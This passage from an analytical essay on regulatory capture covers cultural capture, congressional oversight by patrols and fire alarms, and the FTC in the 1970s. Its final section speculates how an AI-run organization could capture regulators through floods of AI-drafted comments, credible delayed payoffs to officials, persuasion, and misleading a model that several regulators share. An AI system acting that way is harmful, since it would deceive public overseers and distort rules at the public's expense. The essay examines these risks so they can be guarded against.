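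The OCC's part in a 1990s lawsuit is more ambiguous. A Californian sued Citibank over late fees that she said state law prohibited. During the case, the OCC proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. This left Citibank subject only to the law of South Dakota, where it had based its credit card business because of the favourable rules. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency. The rule made a national charter more valuable, which benefited the OCC because it was funded by fees from national banks. But fifteen states supported Citibank, while twenty-five supported the customer, and Kwak accepts that freeing banks from fifty sets of fee rules could plausibly have made credit cheaper.

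The Federal Reserve earns most of its income from its own investments, so it had no fees to protect when it declined to enforce consumer protection law against mortgage lenders owned by bank holding companies. Shared belief or a simple mistake explains that decision more easily, although individual officials may have been thinking of later jobs. Shared beliefs probably influenced regulators before 2008, but nobody has been able to determine how much of those beliefs came from social ties and how much from economics textbooks.

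### Who testified about AI

Beliefs can also influence policy before there is an agency to capture. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified for a total of 15 hours. She reports that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, and argues that their accounts of what AI would do also served to justify particular kinds of regulation and to make the alternatives look infeasible or even anti-American.

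A witness list can narrow a debate without anyone saying anything false. Suppose every witness compares a federal licence for AI developers with voluntary standards. The senators may question them closely and choose sensibly between the two, but they are less likely to consider making developers pay for the harm they cause if nobody mentions it. Leach cites an earlier example from Ari Waldman, who found that technology executives had described privacy as a matter of users' control in more than fifteen Senate hearings between 2015 and 2020. A legislator who accepts that description will look for better consent forms and see little reason to limit how much data companies may collect.

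Such framing may never change a bill or a rule, so it does not yet amount to capture. Senators may invite companies in order to challenge them. Witnesses also may not share their employers' views. Insiders may be a company's most damaging critics, and one of the six hearings was called "Insiders' Perspectives".

Leach writes that AI models copy rather than learn or understand, which many AI researchers would dispute. If those researchers are right, some of what she considers a misunderstanding spread by industry may be an accurate description of the technology.

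### Can any disagreement be called capture?

The main objection to cultural capture is that it lets people describe their opponents' beliefs as symptoms of capture. Critics have accused the Environmental Protection Agency of being captured by environmental groups, with much the same reasoning that others apply to banks. Everyone's beliefs have social origins, including those of the economists who warned about the housing bubble, so finding such an origin does not show that a belief is wrong. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) says the hard part of writing his paper was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". In a later post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) "completely" concedes that cultural capture is difficult to prove.

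*Cultural Capture of Competition Policy* (2022) uses a narrower definition, under which private-sector representatives must have "disproportionate social influence" on officials' views. This definition is useful only if researchers can say what proportionate influence would be. Comparing officials who handle similar cases can supply a standard, provided researchers record each official's exposure to the industry, such as years of employment in it or meetings with its staff, before the official makes any decision.

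Suppose an agency supervises both banks and insurers, assigns cases by a fixed schedule, and downgrades the following shares of firms:

| | Banks | Insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors who used to work in banking | 10% | 18% |
| Other supervisors | 16% | 20% |

The former bankers are 2 percentage points more lenient with insurers, which may just reflect their temperament, but 6 points more lenient with banks. The extra 4 points need another explanation, which could be expertise if former bankers are better at recognising a sound bank. Researchers could check this by following the banks that received good ratings. If those rated by former bankers failed more often, expertise would be a poor explanation.

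Rotating staff could help separate the channels. If a supervisor is lenient because she knows the people at one bank, her successor should be stricter there, and she should be stricter at her next bank until she gets to know its staff. If she is lenient because she identifies with bankers in general, she should be just as lenient at the new bank. Veltrop and de Haan measured how long people had worked as supervisors, not how long they had dealt with the same firm. They say their results do not support rotation because time at the agency did not affect identification with the industry, but their regression shows that longer-serving supervisors identified with it slightly more.

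Even a clear result would show bias rather than capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, unless the industry had deliberately cultivated the officials. Cultivation is sometimes easy to document, but it is much harder to show that it changed a rule. For example, AT&T sent the Federal Communications Commission 1,530 cupcakes in December 2010, while the agency was writing rules on internet traffic.

An agency can try to reduce bias without proving that anyone is captured. It can rotate supervisors between firms, but new supervisors have to learn about each firm, and the agency loses relationships that may have encouraged the firm's staff to share information. Kwak suggests appointing "devil's advocates" inside agencies to argue against the prevailing view. He cites an experiment in which people playing opponents in a lawsuit had to list the weaknesses of their own case. Doing so removed their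 bias in their own favour and made them more likely to settle.

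## How legislatures supervise agencies: police patrols and fire alarms

A captured agency is unlikely to appoint its own devil's advocates, so the legislature may have to notice the problem. Scholars once doubted that the US Congress would, citing its infrequent hearings on regulators and cursory reviews of their budgets and appointments. According to MacDonald (2023), early researchers relied on case studies of a handful of committees and concluded that Congress did too little oversight.

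In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) offered a different explanation, based on a distinction between two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's actions on their own initiative. Examples in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare include reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators set up rules that help citizens and interest groups monitor an agency and complain about it, and then wait for complaints.

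McCubbins and Schwartz argued that rational legislators would usually prefer fire alarms. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year and 20 of them wrongly harm voters. A committee with time to review 100 decisions at random would find about two of the 20. If voters complain about half of the harmful decisions, the committee learns of ten without searching. These are also harms that voters have noticed, and legislators get much more credit for fixing them than for preventing harms before anyone feels them.

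Fire alarms also work well when laws are vague. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a summary by graduate students, explains that legislators often state their goals so ambiguously that violations are hard to detect unless somebody complains. If a statute requires "reasonable" rates, for example, an inspector may not know whether a rate breaks the law, but the customers who pay it can say why they object.

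Infrequent hearings therefore do not necessarily mean that Congress neglects agencies, but they do not show that it controls them either. Congress may also patrol more than early research suggested. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, concludes from new data that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) also say that committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies.

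### How procedures create alarms

People can raise an alarm only if they learn what an agency is doing and have some way to object. McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that legislators use administrative procedures to make this possible. They developed the argument two years later. As McCubbins, Noll and Weingast put it in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, procedures can steer an agency towards what the coalition behind a law wanted, even if the coalition's members never monitor the agency. Several common procedures can serve this purpose:

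- Public notice of a proposed rule gives affected groups time to contact a legislator before the rule takes effect.
- A comment period, besides supplying the agency with evidence, shows legislators who objects and why.
- Standing, the right to bring a case to court, determines who can challenge the agency there.
- The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. A drug company has to prove that a new medicine is safe, whereas OSHA had to prove that benzene was dangerous.

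Legislators can use these rules to favour particular groups, which political scientists call stacking the deck. If they want a programme to help farmers, they can give farmers early notice and the right to sue, and make the farmers' opponents prove their case. The agency will then tend to favour farmers even after the law's sponsors have left office. An industry that helps write such procedures could benefit for decades without lobbying the agency much.

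Procedures do not always work this way. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined the comment process during a major reform of how Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to those the reform was meant to benefit. This may be because people facing a loss protest more than people expecting a gain.

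### Why an alarm may change nothing

Complaints achieve little unless someone in the legislature acts on them. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that procedures may reduce but do not eliminate the need for individual legislators to intervene. Legislators may also be unable to restore the policy they originally agreed on, because a new law needs the consent of the House, the Senate and usually the president.

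McCubbins and colleagues use a spatial model to explain the problem, in which policies are points and each participant prefers policies closer to their own ideal. Suppose a pollution rule can be anywhere from 0 (no control) to 100 (very strict). The House wants 40, the Senate 60 and the president 80, and they compromise on 55. If the agency enforces the law at only 45, the House will block any bill to restore 55, because 45 is closer to its ideal of 40.

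If the agency goes as low as 30, all three will want a stricter rule. But the House will reject anything above 50, which is as far from its ideal of 40 as 30 is. The new law will therefore fall between 40 and 50 instead of restoring the original compromise.

An industry therefore needs all three to pass a favourable law, but only one of them to keep a lenient enforcement decision in place. The example covers a single round of bargaining, and legislators who deal with an agency every year have other ways to put pressure on it. Still, they have a reason to constrain an agency beforehand, because correcting it afterwards is difficult. In 1977 Congress required the EPA to keep a more detailed written record when it made clean air rules, and to state its intentions and reasons more clearly.

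### Did Congress control the Federal Trade Commission?

In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the largest oil and cereal companies, investigated used-car dealers and undertakers, and tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children. By 1979 many people thought the agency was out of control. The Senate held hostile hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted the proceedings on children's advertising and limited the FTC's powers.

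In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (1983), Weingast and Moran extended Stigler and Peltzman's approach to include a legislature and argued that the FTC had been following Congress all along. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, their 1982 article on the same research, describes hearings as a punishment that Congress rarely has to use if agencies fear it. Infrequent hearings would then be consistent with either strong control or none, so they looked at whether the FTC's work changed with the views of its overseers.

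They measured senators' support for consumer activism by their ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group. These ratings correctly predicted 82 percent of senators' votes on FTC issues. Between 1964 and 1976, when the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC had higher ratings, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer protection law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protected small businesses.

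After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's fourteen members remained, and the subcommittee shrank to six. Its average rating fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. Weingast and Moran concluded that the new members were punishing the FTC for doing what their predecessors had wanted. A change in the members in charge may also explain why Congress ordered a used-car rule in 1975 and vetoed it in 1982. McChesney instead saw the episode as a threat that legislators created and then took payment to remove.

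Two critics disputed Weingast and Moran's 1982 article in *Congress and the FTC*, an exchange of letters in Regulation, the magazine that had published it. Paul Chassy argued that Robinson-Patman cases fell mainly because the FTC's chairman had left, and that consumer cases fell because the agency had turned to writing general rules. Robert Katzmann objected that the study concentrated on one Senate subcommittee and ignored the House. He added that the subcommittee's membership changed while business lobbying was becoming more sophisticated and the public was losing faith in regulation. Weingast and Moran replied that internal factors such as lawyers' professional norms could not explain why the mix of cases varied so closely with the subcommittee's membership from year to year.

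The political scientist Terry Moe made a broader criticism in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, he argued that the theory explained how Congress could control an agency but only assumed that it did. Agencies also answer to the president, who appoints their leaders. President Nixon's appointees at the FTC had dismissed many of its political appointees and turned it into an active consumer regulator, while some members of Congress resisted losing jobs they could hand out. Moe also argued that the study's statistical results were spurious. However, *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission* lists encouragement from Congress, critical reports and a Supreme Court decision among the things that helped Nixon's appointees.

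The study shows that the FTC's caseload changed along with its overseers' views, but a change in public opinion could have affected both. Moe's criticism of the sanctions available to Congress is particularly relevant to capture. Congress can restrain an overzealous agency by cutting its budget, but cutting the budget of an agency that is failing to enforce the law will make it enforce even less. The threat of budget cuts is therefore least useful against corrosive capture.

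Stronger legislative control would not necessarily prevent capture. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight has a significant effect on agencies, although Congress is poorly designed for it. But Weingast and Moran thought the oversight committees might be quite unrepresentative of Congress as a whole. If so, an industry that wins over a committee can influence an agency without approaching the agency's officials.

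### Firms complain more often than the public

Large firms can afford to challenge every decision that hurts them, while members of the public seldom have enough at stake to complain. Suppose an unbiased agency makes 200 errors, of which 100 favour industry at the public's expense and 100 harm industry. The public reports 10 percent of the errors that hurt it, firms report 80 percent of those that hurt them, and the legislature corrects every reported error. This leaves 90 errors that favour industry and 20 that harm it.

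| | Errors favouring industry | Errors harming industry |
|---|---|---|
| Agency makes | 100 | 100 |
| Legislature corrects | 10 | 80 |
| Errors left | 90 | 20 |

The legislature has removed 90 errors and introduced none, but most of the remaining errors favour industry. It would be odd to call this capture, because the firms told no lies and every correction was right. But anyone who looked only at the final record might conclude that the agency was biased. The final record would balance only if the agency made about 164 errors against industry and 36 in its favour.

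Officials may then become biased themselves. If an official wrongly rules against a firm, she has an 80 percent chance of Congress overruling her. If she wrongly rules for it, the chance is only 10 percent. An official who cared only about avoiding this would side with the firm whenever she thought it had more than about an 11 percent chance of being right, because at that point the two risks are equal:

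*0.11 × 80% ≈ 0.89 × 10%*

The courts can add to the imbalance. A firm that loses a case before the FTC can appeal. But Kovacic and Winerman note in *The Federal Trade Commission as an Independent Agency* (2015) that no court reviews an FTC decision not to prosecute, so consumers who think the agency has been too lenient have to persuade politicians instead.

Firms may have used fire alarms successfully against the FTC after 1979. In a lecture, Pertschuk (1981) described the 1980 law that curbed the agency as a triumph of business lobbying, in which firms presented the protection of profits as regulatory reform. He chaired the FTC at the time, so he was not neutral, and many of the agency's critics sincerely thought it had gone too far.

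Fire alarms favour whoever can see a harm and connect it to the agency's decision, which is not always industry. This may help to explain the caution that Shleifer criticised at the FDA, because patients injured by a drug are more likely to complain than patients harmed by a delay in approving it.

Some harms have no identifiable victim for years. If a chemical causes cancer 20 years after exposure, nobody can complain of the illness when the agency approves it. Even the eventual patients may not know the cause, and by then the officials responsible may have retired. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* makes the related argument that regulation of complex risks becomes biased and inconsistent when politicians rely on simple methods of oversight and receive information too crude for the subject.

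### False alarms

A firm may complain about a correct decision in the hope of changing it. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions against firms, of which 100 are wrong. Firms complain about 80 of the wrong decisions and 20 percent of the 900 correct ones, which makes 260 complaints, about 31 percent of them justified. A legislature that reversed every decision firms complained about would correct 80 errors and create 180 new ones, all in the industry's favour.

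Legislators can learn from a biased complainant if they understand its motives. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) models a legislator who must decide whether to accept an agency's proposal or keep the existing policy. She can investigate the proposal herself or listen to someone who knows more about it but may want to mislead her. She can trust that person if he has no motive to lie, for example because he wants the same outcome. He also has less reason to lie if lying would hurt him.

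Penalizing false complaints can make fire alarms more informative. If overturning a sound decision would be worth $1 million to a firm, a baseless complaint with a 10 percent chance of success is worth $100,000. A fine of $120,000 would deter the complaint if the firm were sure to be fined. But a consumer with a genuine claim for $500 might also stay silent, for fear that officials would wrongly judge her complaint baseless. Unless penalties exempted honest mistakes, people with small claims would be the first to stop complaining.

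Some false alarms come from politicians. Kovacic and Winerman describe how legislators and presidents may demand a search for a petrol cartel when prices have obviously risen because a hurricane damaged refineries. Such investigations calm the public at best, and they use up staff who could be looking for real cartels.

### When patrols are worth their cost

Patrols are most useful where alarms would come too late or not at all. A patrol is worth its cost if

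*q × f × H × (1 − a) > c*

Here *q* is the chance that a decision is wrong, *f* is the chance that a patrol would find the error, *H* is the harm the error would do if uncorrected, and *c* is the cost of the patrol. The share of that harm that an alarm would prevent without a patrol is *a*.

Suppose it costs $100,000 to review a permit for a chemical plant. One permit in 100 contains an error that would do $30 million of harm, and a review would find it 80 percent of the time. If nobody else would notice the error, a review prevents $240,000 of harm on average, so it is worth doing. If neighbours would complain early enough to prevent 90 percent of the harm, a review prevents only another $24,000 on average, less than it costs.

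Complaints prevent little of the harm when the victims can't see it or are too poor or disorganized to complain. Patrols are also needed when the damage is irreversible, even if the victims are well organized. If the plant's neighbours would discover the problem only after it had poisoned their groundwater, their complaint might prevent just 20 percent of the harm. A review would then save $192,000 on average.

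A patrol can also reduce the imbalance that complaints leave behind. In the earlier example, 90 errors favouring industry and 20 harming it remained. A random audit doesn't depend on who complains, so auditing 30 percent of the remaining decisions would find about 27 of the 90 and 6 of the 20. The gap between the two kinds of error would fall from 70 to 49. If consumer advocates instead raised the public's reporting rate from 10 percent to 40 percent, the gap would fall further, to 40, without any audit. But advocates cannot report harms that nobody has discovered, so audits would still be needed for those.

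Legislators have little reason to fund patrols, however, because they get the least credit for addressing hidden harms, which are the ones that most need patrols. Patrols also require staff, and MacDonald reports that all House committees lost substantial staff resources after reforms in 1995. Congress can delegate the work to its own watchdog, now called the Government Accountability Office. A law requiring that office to audit a random sample of each agency's decisions would make it harder for a committee friendly to the industry to steer audits away from embarrassing cases, though the committee could still ignore the results.

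## Which capture mechanisms an AI-run organization could exploit more easily

In an AI-run organization, AI systems do most of the work and make most of the operating decisions. It might be a company whose human owners sign what the law requires a person to sign, while AI systems set prices, negotiate with suppliers and deal with regulators. Today's AI companies are not AI-run, because people run them, however much AI they use. There is no documented case of an AI-run organization capturing a regulator, so any comparison with ordinary firms is an inference from theories of capture and from what people have already done with AI tools.

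The comparison assumes that an AI-run organization has no more money or legal rights than a human-run competitor, but has two other advantages. First, once its systems are in place, it can produce expert work such as legal briefs and statistical analyses at very low marginal cost. Second, it can follow every proceeding at once without tiring, and it remembers years of dealings with an agency even if nobody who took part still works there. Much of the advantage disappears if regulators and opponents can get the same expert work just as cheaply.

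The table shows the changes these assumptions lead us to expect. All of them are inferences.

| Mechanism | Change for an AI-run organization | Could others gain too? |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and complaints | Much cheaper | Yes, but officials still have to check the answers |
| Selective evidence | Cheaper for calculations, not for physical tests | Yes, if they can see the data |
| Side payments | Promises may be more credible, but jobs are harder to offer | Investigators may find better records |
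| Dealing with several regulators | Easier to follow them all | Regulators can compare what they receive |
| Rules that burden rivals | Cheaper to comply | Rivals may buy the same help |
| Shared beliefs | Weaker social ties, possibly stronger persuasion | Opponents can persuade too |
| Votes and campaign money | No cheaper, and fewer employees who vote | Little change |

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) provides a baseline for human-run companies. It draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the AI industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, 9 information management and 7 influence through status. These counts reflect experts' impressions and do not measure how well each method works. Several of the methods depend heavily on written analysis, which an AI-run organization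 could produce cheaply.

In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies. It was right 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.9 percent for always answering "no." It also wrote letters to the bills' sponsors. Its first letter for a drug company supported a bill on negotiating drug prices and asked for nothing that particularly suited the company. Nay then told it to seek changes that would raise profits but to give broader reasons for them, and the next letter asked the government to take research and marketing costs into account. The accuracy figures are outdated because today's systems are much stronger, but the second letter is still relevant because it shows that software can draft the kind of public reason for a rule that Yandle's bootleggers needed Baptists to supply.

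### Why submissions should change most

Technical comments are expensive mainly because skilled people have to write them. Suppose an objection to a proposed rule costs $4,000 to draft and takes the agency five hours to answer. A firm with $400,000 can submit 100 objections, which take the agency 500 hours to answer. If AI cuts the drafting cost to $20, the firm can submit 20,000 for the same money, and the agency needs 100,000 hours to answer them.

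| | People draft | AI drafts | AI drafts and AI helps the agency answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections for $400,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Agency time per answer | 5 hours | 5 hours | 3 minutes |
| Total agency time | 500 hours | 100,000 hours | 1,000 hours |

Without AI of its own, the agency would need about 50 people working full time for a year. With AI, it still spends twice as long as it did at first, because the work of answering an objection has fallen by a factor of 100 and the work of producing one by a factor of 200. Three minutes is also very little time for an official to check an answer that a court may later examine.

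Cheap drafting also makes weak objections worth submitting. If a successful objection is worth $500,000, one that costs $4,000 to draft breaks even at a 1 in 125 chance of success, while one that costs $20 breaks even at 1 in 25,000.

One organization would rarely have 20,000 different objections to a single rule, though. Covering the 22 significant issues that Wagner and her colleagues counted in an average air pollution rule costs $88,000 at the old price and $440 at the new one, so $400,000 would pay for comments on about 900 rules instead of four. An AI-run organization may therefore gain more from commenting on every rule than from overwhelming one agency. It could also prepare detailed drafts before an agency started work, as one company did for the EPA.

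The number of comments an agency receives carries little legal weight. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider it. Agencies can also answer similar comments together. AI makes this harder by wording each comment differently, but an agency can still group them by argument.

The quality of AI-written comments may matter more. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million public comments on American federal rules and asked language models how proposed rules should change. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' feedback matched what real commenters had said. The models criticised proposals in general terms and offered fewer citations and less practical experience than people did. An AI-run organization could probably be more specific because it would have its own cost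 and engineering records to draw on.

Specific comments can influence the text of a rule. Agencies adopted the wording of about 11 percent of the comments that Spangher and colleagues matched to changed provisions, and 26 percent of those matched to newly added ones. These figures exclude unchanged provisions, so they overstate a typical comment's chance of success.

Complaints to legislators would also become easier to make, which could make them less informative, because the effort of complaining discourages firms from pursuing some hopeless cases. In the earlier example, 31 percent of firms' complaints were justified. If complaining took almost no effort, firms might complain about all 1,000 decisions against them, of which only 100 were wrong. A complaint would then be no evidence that the decision was wrong.

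Selective evidence is a more limited risk, because AI makes calculations easier but not two-year animal studies. A firm that could reanalyse existing data in 50 ways would probably find a few favourable results to send the regulator, whatever the truth. A regulator with the same data could run its own analyses just as easily, so access to the data would matter more than it does now.

### What has happened so far

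The broadest evidence concerns government services in general. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for surges in demand that strained a service and that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. They searched 12 countries and found 84 cases in 11 of them. In 87 percent of the cases, AI helped people write sophisticated text with little effort. Some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

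Very little of this looks like regulatory capture. Ten of the 84 cases concern regulatory complaints and reporting, and Schmitz and colleagues give no count of firms trying to influence regulators. Most cases involve ordinary people acting in good faith, though a few involve organized campaigns, notably mass requests for government records and mass challenges to voter registrations. The study also cannot show that AI caused the surges, some of which began before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

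Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest risk in services where a successful submission is valuable and where the difficulty of making one has kept numbers down. In rulemaking, a company's objection to an expensive rule meets both conditions, and the agency may be legally required to answer it.

Two Californian campaigns come closer to the methods an AI-run organization might use. In the first, the board of Southern California's air pollution authority considered rules in June 2025 that would impose fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reports that more than 20,000 opposing comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. The board usually received only a handful of comments on an agenda item. It rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5, against its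 staff's recommendation, according to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026).

The authority's staff then contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages. CiviClick's chief executive said the senders might have forgotten and that AI had not written the campaign's letters. The consultant who ran the campaign said almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rules, so the board might have rejected them without the emails. The case shows that a hired platform can produce a very large number of comments, but it does not show that AI wrote them or that they decided the vote.

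In the second campaign, a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters to the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator about a rule on gas water heaters. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that the Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. The regulator's staff recommended a one-year delay. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the same quarter, but the council did not say what the money was for. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) says that ten residents denied sending letters in their names. If their denials are true, the dishonest part was the use of their identities, which does not require AI.

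Evidence from federal agencies is weaker still. The Advocate described suspicious comments on a federal gun rule but found it impossible to prove fraud, because real people might have used a text generator that a campaign group sent them. None of these cases is a confirmed AI-written campaign before an American regulator, and people organized the two California cases.

Until recently, people could also fake public interest in a federal rule without AI. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that anyone who attached a file to a comment could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the government's website added that number to its comment count. When they tested this, the count for one proposal rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on another proposal that had received about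 164,000. The government removed the question from the form in September 2026.

Agencies can respond to a flood of submissions by making each one more expensive. If the agency in the earlier example charged $100 per objection, the cost of a human-drafted objection would rise by 2.5 percent, while the cost of an AI-drafted one would rise to six times its previous level. The $400,000 budget would then buy about 3,300 AI-drafted objections instead of 20,000. But a resident with one complaint would also have to pay $100, and Schmitz and colleagues warn that such measures burden poorer people most. Making the first few objections free would solve this only if the agency could check identities, since an organization could otherwise divide its objections among many names. A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require each agency to adopt a policy on computer-generated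 and mass comments within a year of the bill becoming law.

### Side payments, jobs and votes

Persistence might make an AI-run organization's promises of later payment easier to believe, though cheap expertise does not make bribes cheaper. An official who stays silent today for a reward in five years has to trust whoever is in charge by then, and an AI-run organization could still be run by the same systems. Suppose a firm owes a former official $100,000, and its reputation for keeping such promises is worth $30,000 a year. A manager who plans to leave in two years counts only $60,000 of that benefit and may refuse to pay. An organization that plans ten years ahead counts $300,000, ignoring interest, and pays. However, its owners could replace or retrain its systems in the meantime, which would make the promise less reliable.

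An AI-run organization employs few people, so it may also be less able to offer officials the usual form of delayed payment, a job with the firm. A bank that hires a former official can plausibly say it needs her knowledge of the rules. An organization with cheap expert systems would find this harder to claim, so more of her salary would look like payment for past favours. It could still pay her indirectly, for example through a human-run consultancy. Having fewer such jobs would also have a downside for the public, because some officials are strict partly to impress future employers.

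An AI-run organization also risks exposure through its records, because AI systems may store their instructions, messages and calculations in far more detail than executives record their informal conversations. If fear of exposure cut the value to a regulator of a dollar from the firm from 40 cents to 10, the reward needed in Laffont and Tirole's model to counter a $1.6 million bribe would fall from $640,000 to $160,000. Records have this effect only if investigators can obtain them, and an organization that expected an investigation might keep fewer.

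Elected politicians would be harder to capture, because they need votes as well as money. Gerald Ford was wary of the truckers and Teamsters in most congressional districts, but a trucking industry run by AI would have owners and hardly any drivers, so it could mobilize far fewer voters. It could still make legal campaign contributions, but they would have no more influence than equal contributions from other donors. Nay thought that campaign donations were arguably more influential than any of the writing tasks he tested.

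### Several regulators and many rivals

Dividing oversight should still make side payments harder for an AI-run organization, because persistence does not lower the price that each regulator would demand.

An AI-run organization would have an advantage in following several agencies, though. This takes a human-run firm a lot of staff time, whereas an AI-run organization could read every decision and adapt its arguments to each agency. An AI-run bank could continually check whether another regulator would give it a better rating. But regulators could also use AI to compare what the organization had told each of them. If it told a price regulator that its fuel was expensive and an environmental agency that the same fuel was cheap, a routine search might reveal the contradiction.

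The danger is greater if the regulators rely on the same AI system. In the earlier merger example, requiring a second, independent approval cut the share of harmful mergers that got through from 20 percent to 4 percent. If both regulators accepted the advice of one model, they would make the same mistakes, and the figure would return to 20 percent. An organization could then mislead both regulators with any argument that misled the model.

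Cheap expertise could also change who gains from burdensome rules. In the earlier example, a small firm spent $1 million a year complying with a rule but earned only $250,000 from the resulting higher price. If most of the compliance work were paperwork, a small AI-run firm might comply for $50,000 and come out $200,000 ahead. It would then have a reason to support the rule, as the large firm already did.

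This advantage might not last. If human-run competitors could buy the same help, their costs would fall too, fewer of them would close, and the price might hardly rise. Paperwork would then be a weaker barrier, though rules that require expensive equipment would work much as before. Human-run firms could also use the same tactic against an AI-run competitor by asking for a rule that a qualified person must approve every important decision. That rule might be a sensible safeguard, but it would burden the AI-run competitor more than them.

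### Beliefs without social ties

Cultural capture, as Kwak describes it, works largely through people. An AI-run organization has fewer people for a regulator to know, no former colleagues inside the agency, and no way to invite anyone into its profession, so friendship and shared careers should have less influence. Officials might still be impressed by a successful technology, as bank regulators were by complex financial models.

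Persuasive ability could make up for some of this. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. But asking for a donation is very different from disputing a pollution limit, where an official has months to decide, hears from the other side and must explain her decision in writing. AI persuasion may also be good for policy if it works by offering better evidence, but it becomes a problem if the AI can make a weak case persuasive and the official has no way to tell.

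Regulators may also come to depend on an AI company's product to do their work. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) discusses a plan by the US Department of Transportation to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Officials believed that AI could do 80 to 90 percent of the work and produce a first draft in 20 minutes. Google's parent company also owns Waymo, whose self-driving cars the department regulates. Nobody has shown that Gemini favours Waymo, but a rule on self-driving cars drafted with Gemini would need an independent check.

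A model might bias a rule without anyone intending it. In tests by Spangher and colleagues, most models' outputs agreed most with government and industry commenters and least with labour unions. An agency that used such a model to predict objections might overlook those of workers. This would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture unless a company had arranged it, but it could still harm the public. The agency could put the same question to a model from a company with no interest in the rule, though that model may have the same bias.

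### Would consumers and agencies gain just as much?

Cheap expertise could also reduce capture. Nay suggests that AI might make lobbying more affordable, particularly for non-profit groups and individual citizens. In Wagner and her colleagues' study, public interest groups missed more than half of the air pollution rules. Answering 22 issues on each of the 90 rules would cost about $7.9 million at $4,000 an issue, but about $40,000 at $20 an issue. A small environmental group could afford $40,000. The saving would make much less difference to a company that could already pay for all the lawyers it needed.

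AI may also make it easier for consumers to complain. In the earlier example of an agency that made 100 errors in each direction, complaints left 70 more errors favouring industry than harming it. If AI raised the public's reporting rate from 10 to 60 percent and the firms' rate from 80 to 100 percent, the gap would shrink to 40. If only the firms used AI, it would grow to 90.

AI does not remove consumers' reason for leaving the work of monitoring rules to others. Even if it cut the cost of understanding a rule from $20 to ten cents, a consumer with $5 at stake and almost no chance of changing the outcome would still lose by making the effort. Groups that already exist should therefore benefit most. Unorganized consumers would gain only if someone offered a service that monitored harmful rules on behalf of many people at once.

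Spangher and colleagues count at least seven US federal agencies that use AI to help analyse comments. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* lists the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as one of them, and reports former officials' warnings that courts may overturn rules written with AI. In FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*, a transport official says that government requests to vendors used to bring in perhaps 10 responses and now bring in 500. The Defense Department has told bidders that it may use AI to help review their proposals.

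The larger benefit may come from checking agencies' decisions. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could let courts, Congress and the public examine large records at much lower cost and find the assumptions a decision depends on. His example is a recent change to one number in the US limits on fine particles in the air, which took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation. An overseer who could search all of that quickly would rely less on the agency's summary, or on an industry's.

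Cheaper checking would also make police patrols worthwhile in more cases. In the earlier chemical plant example, reviewing a permit cost $100,000 and prevented only $24,000 of harm on average if neighbours were likely to complain in time. If AI cut the cost to $10,000 and the review still found 80 percent of errors, it would be worth doing even when neighbours were likely to complain in time.

Whether agencies get these benefits depends on how they use AI. Caputo observes that the federal government is cutting its expert staff while adopting AI, so agencies may use the savings to manage with fewer people instead of checking more carefully. He proposes that courts defer to agencies that audit their AI systems against set standards, which would give agencies a reason to spend some of the savings on checking.

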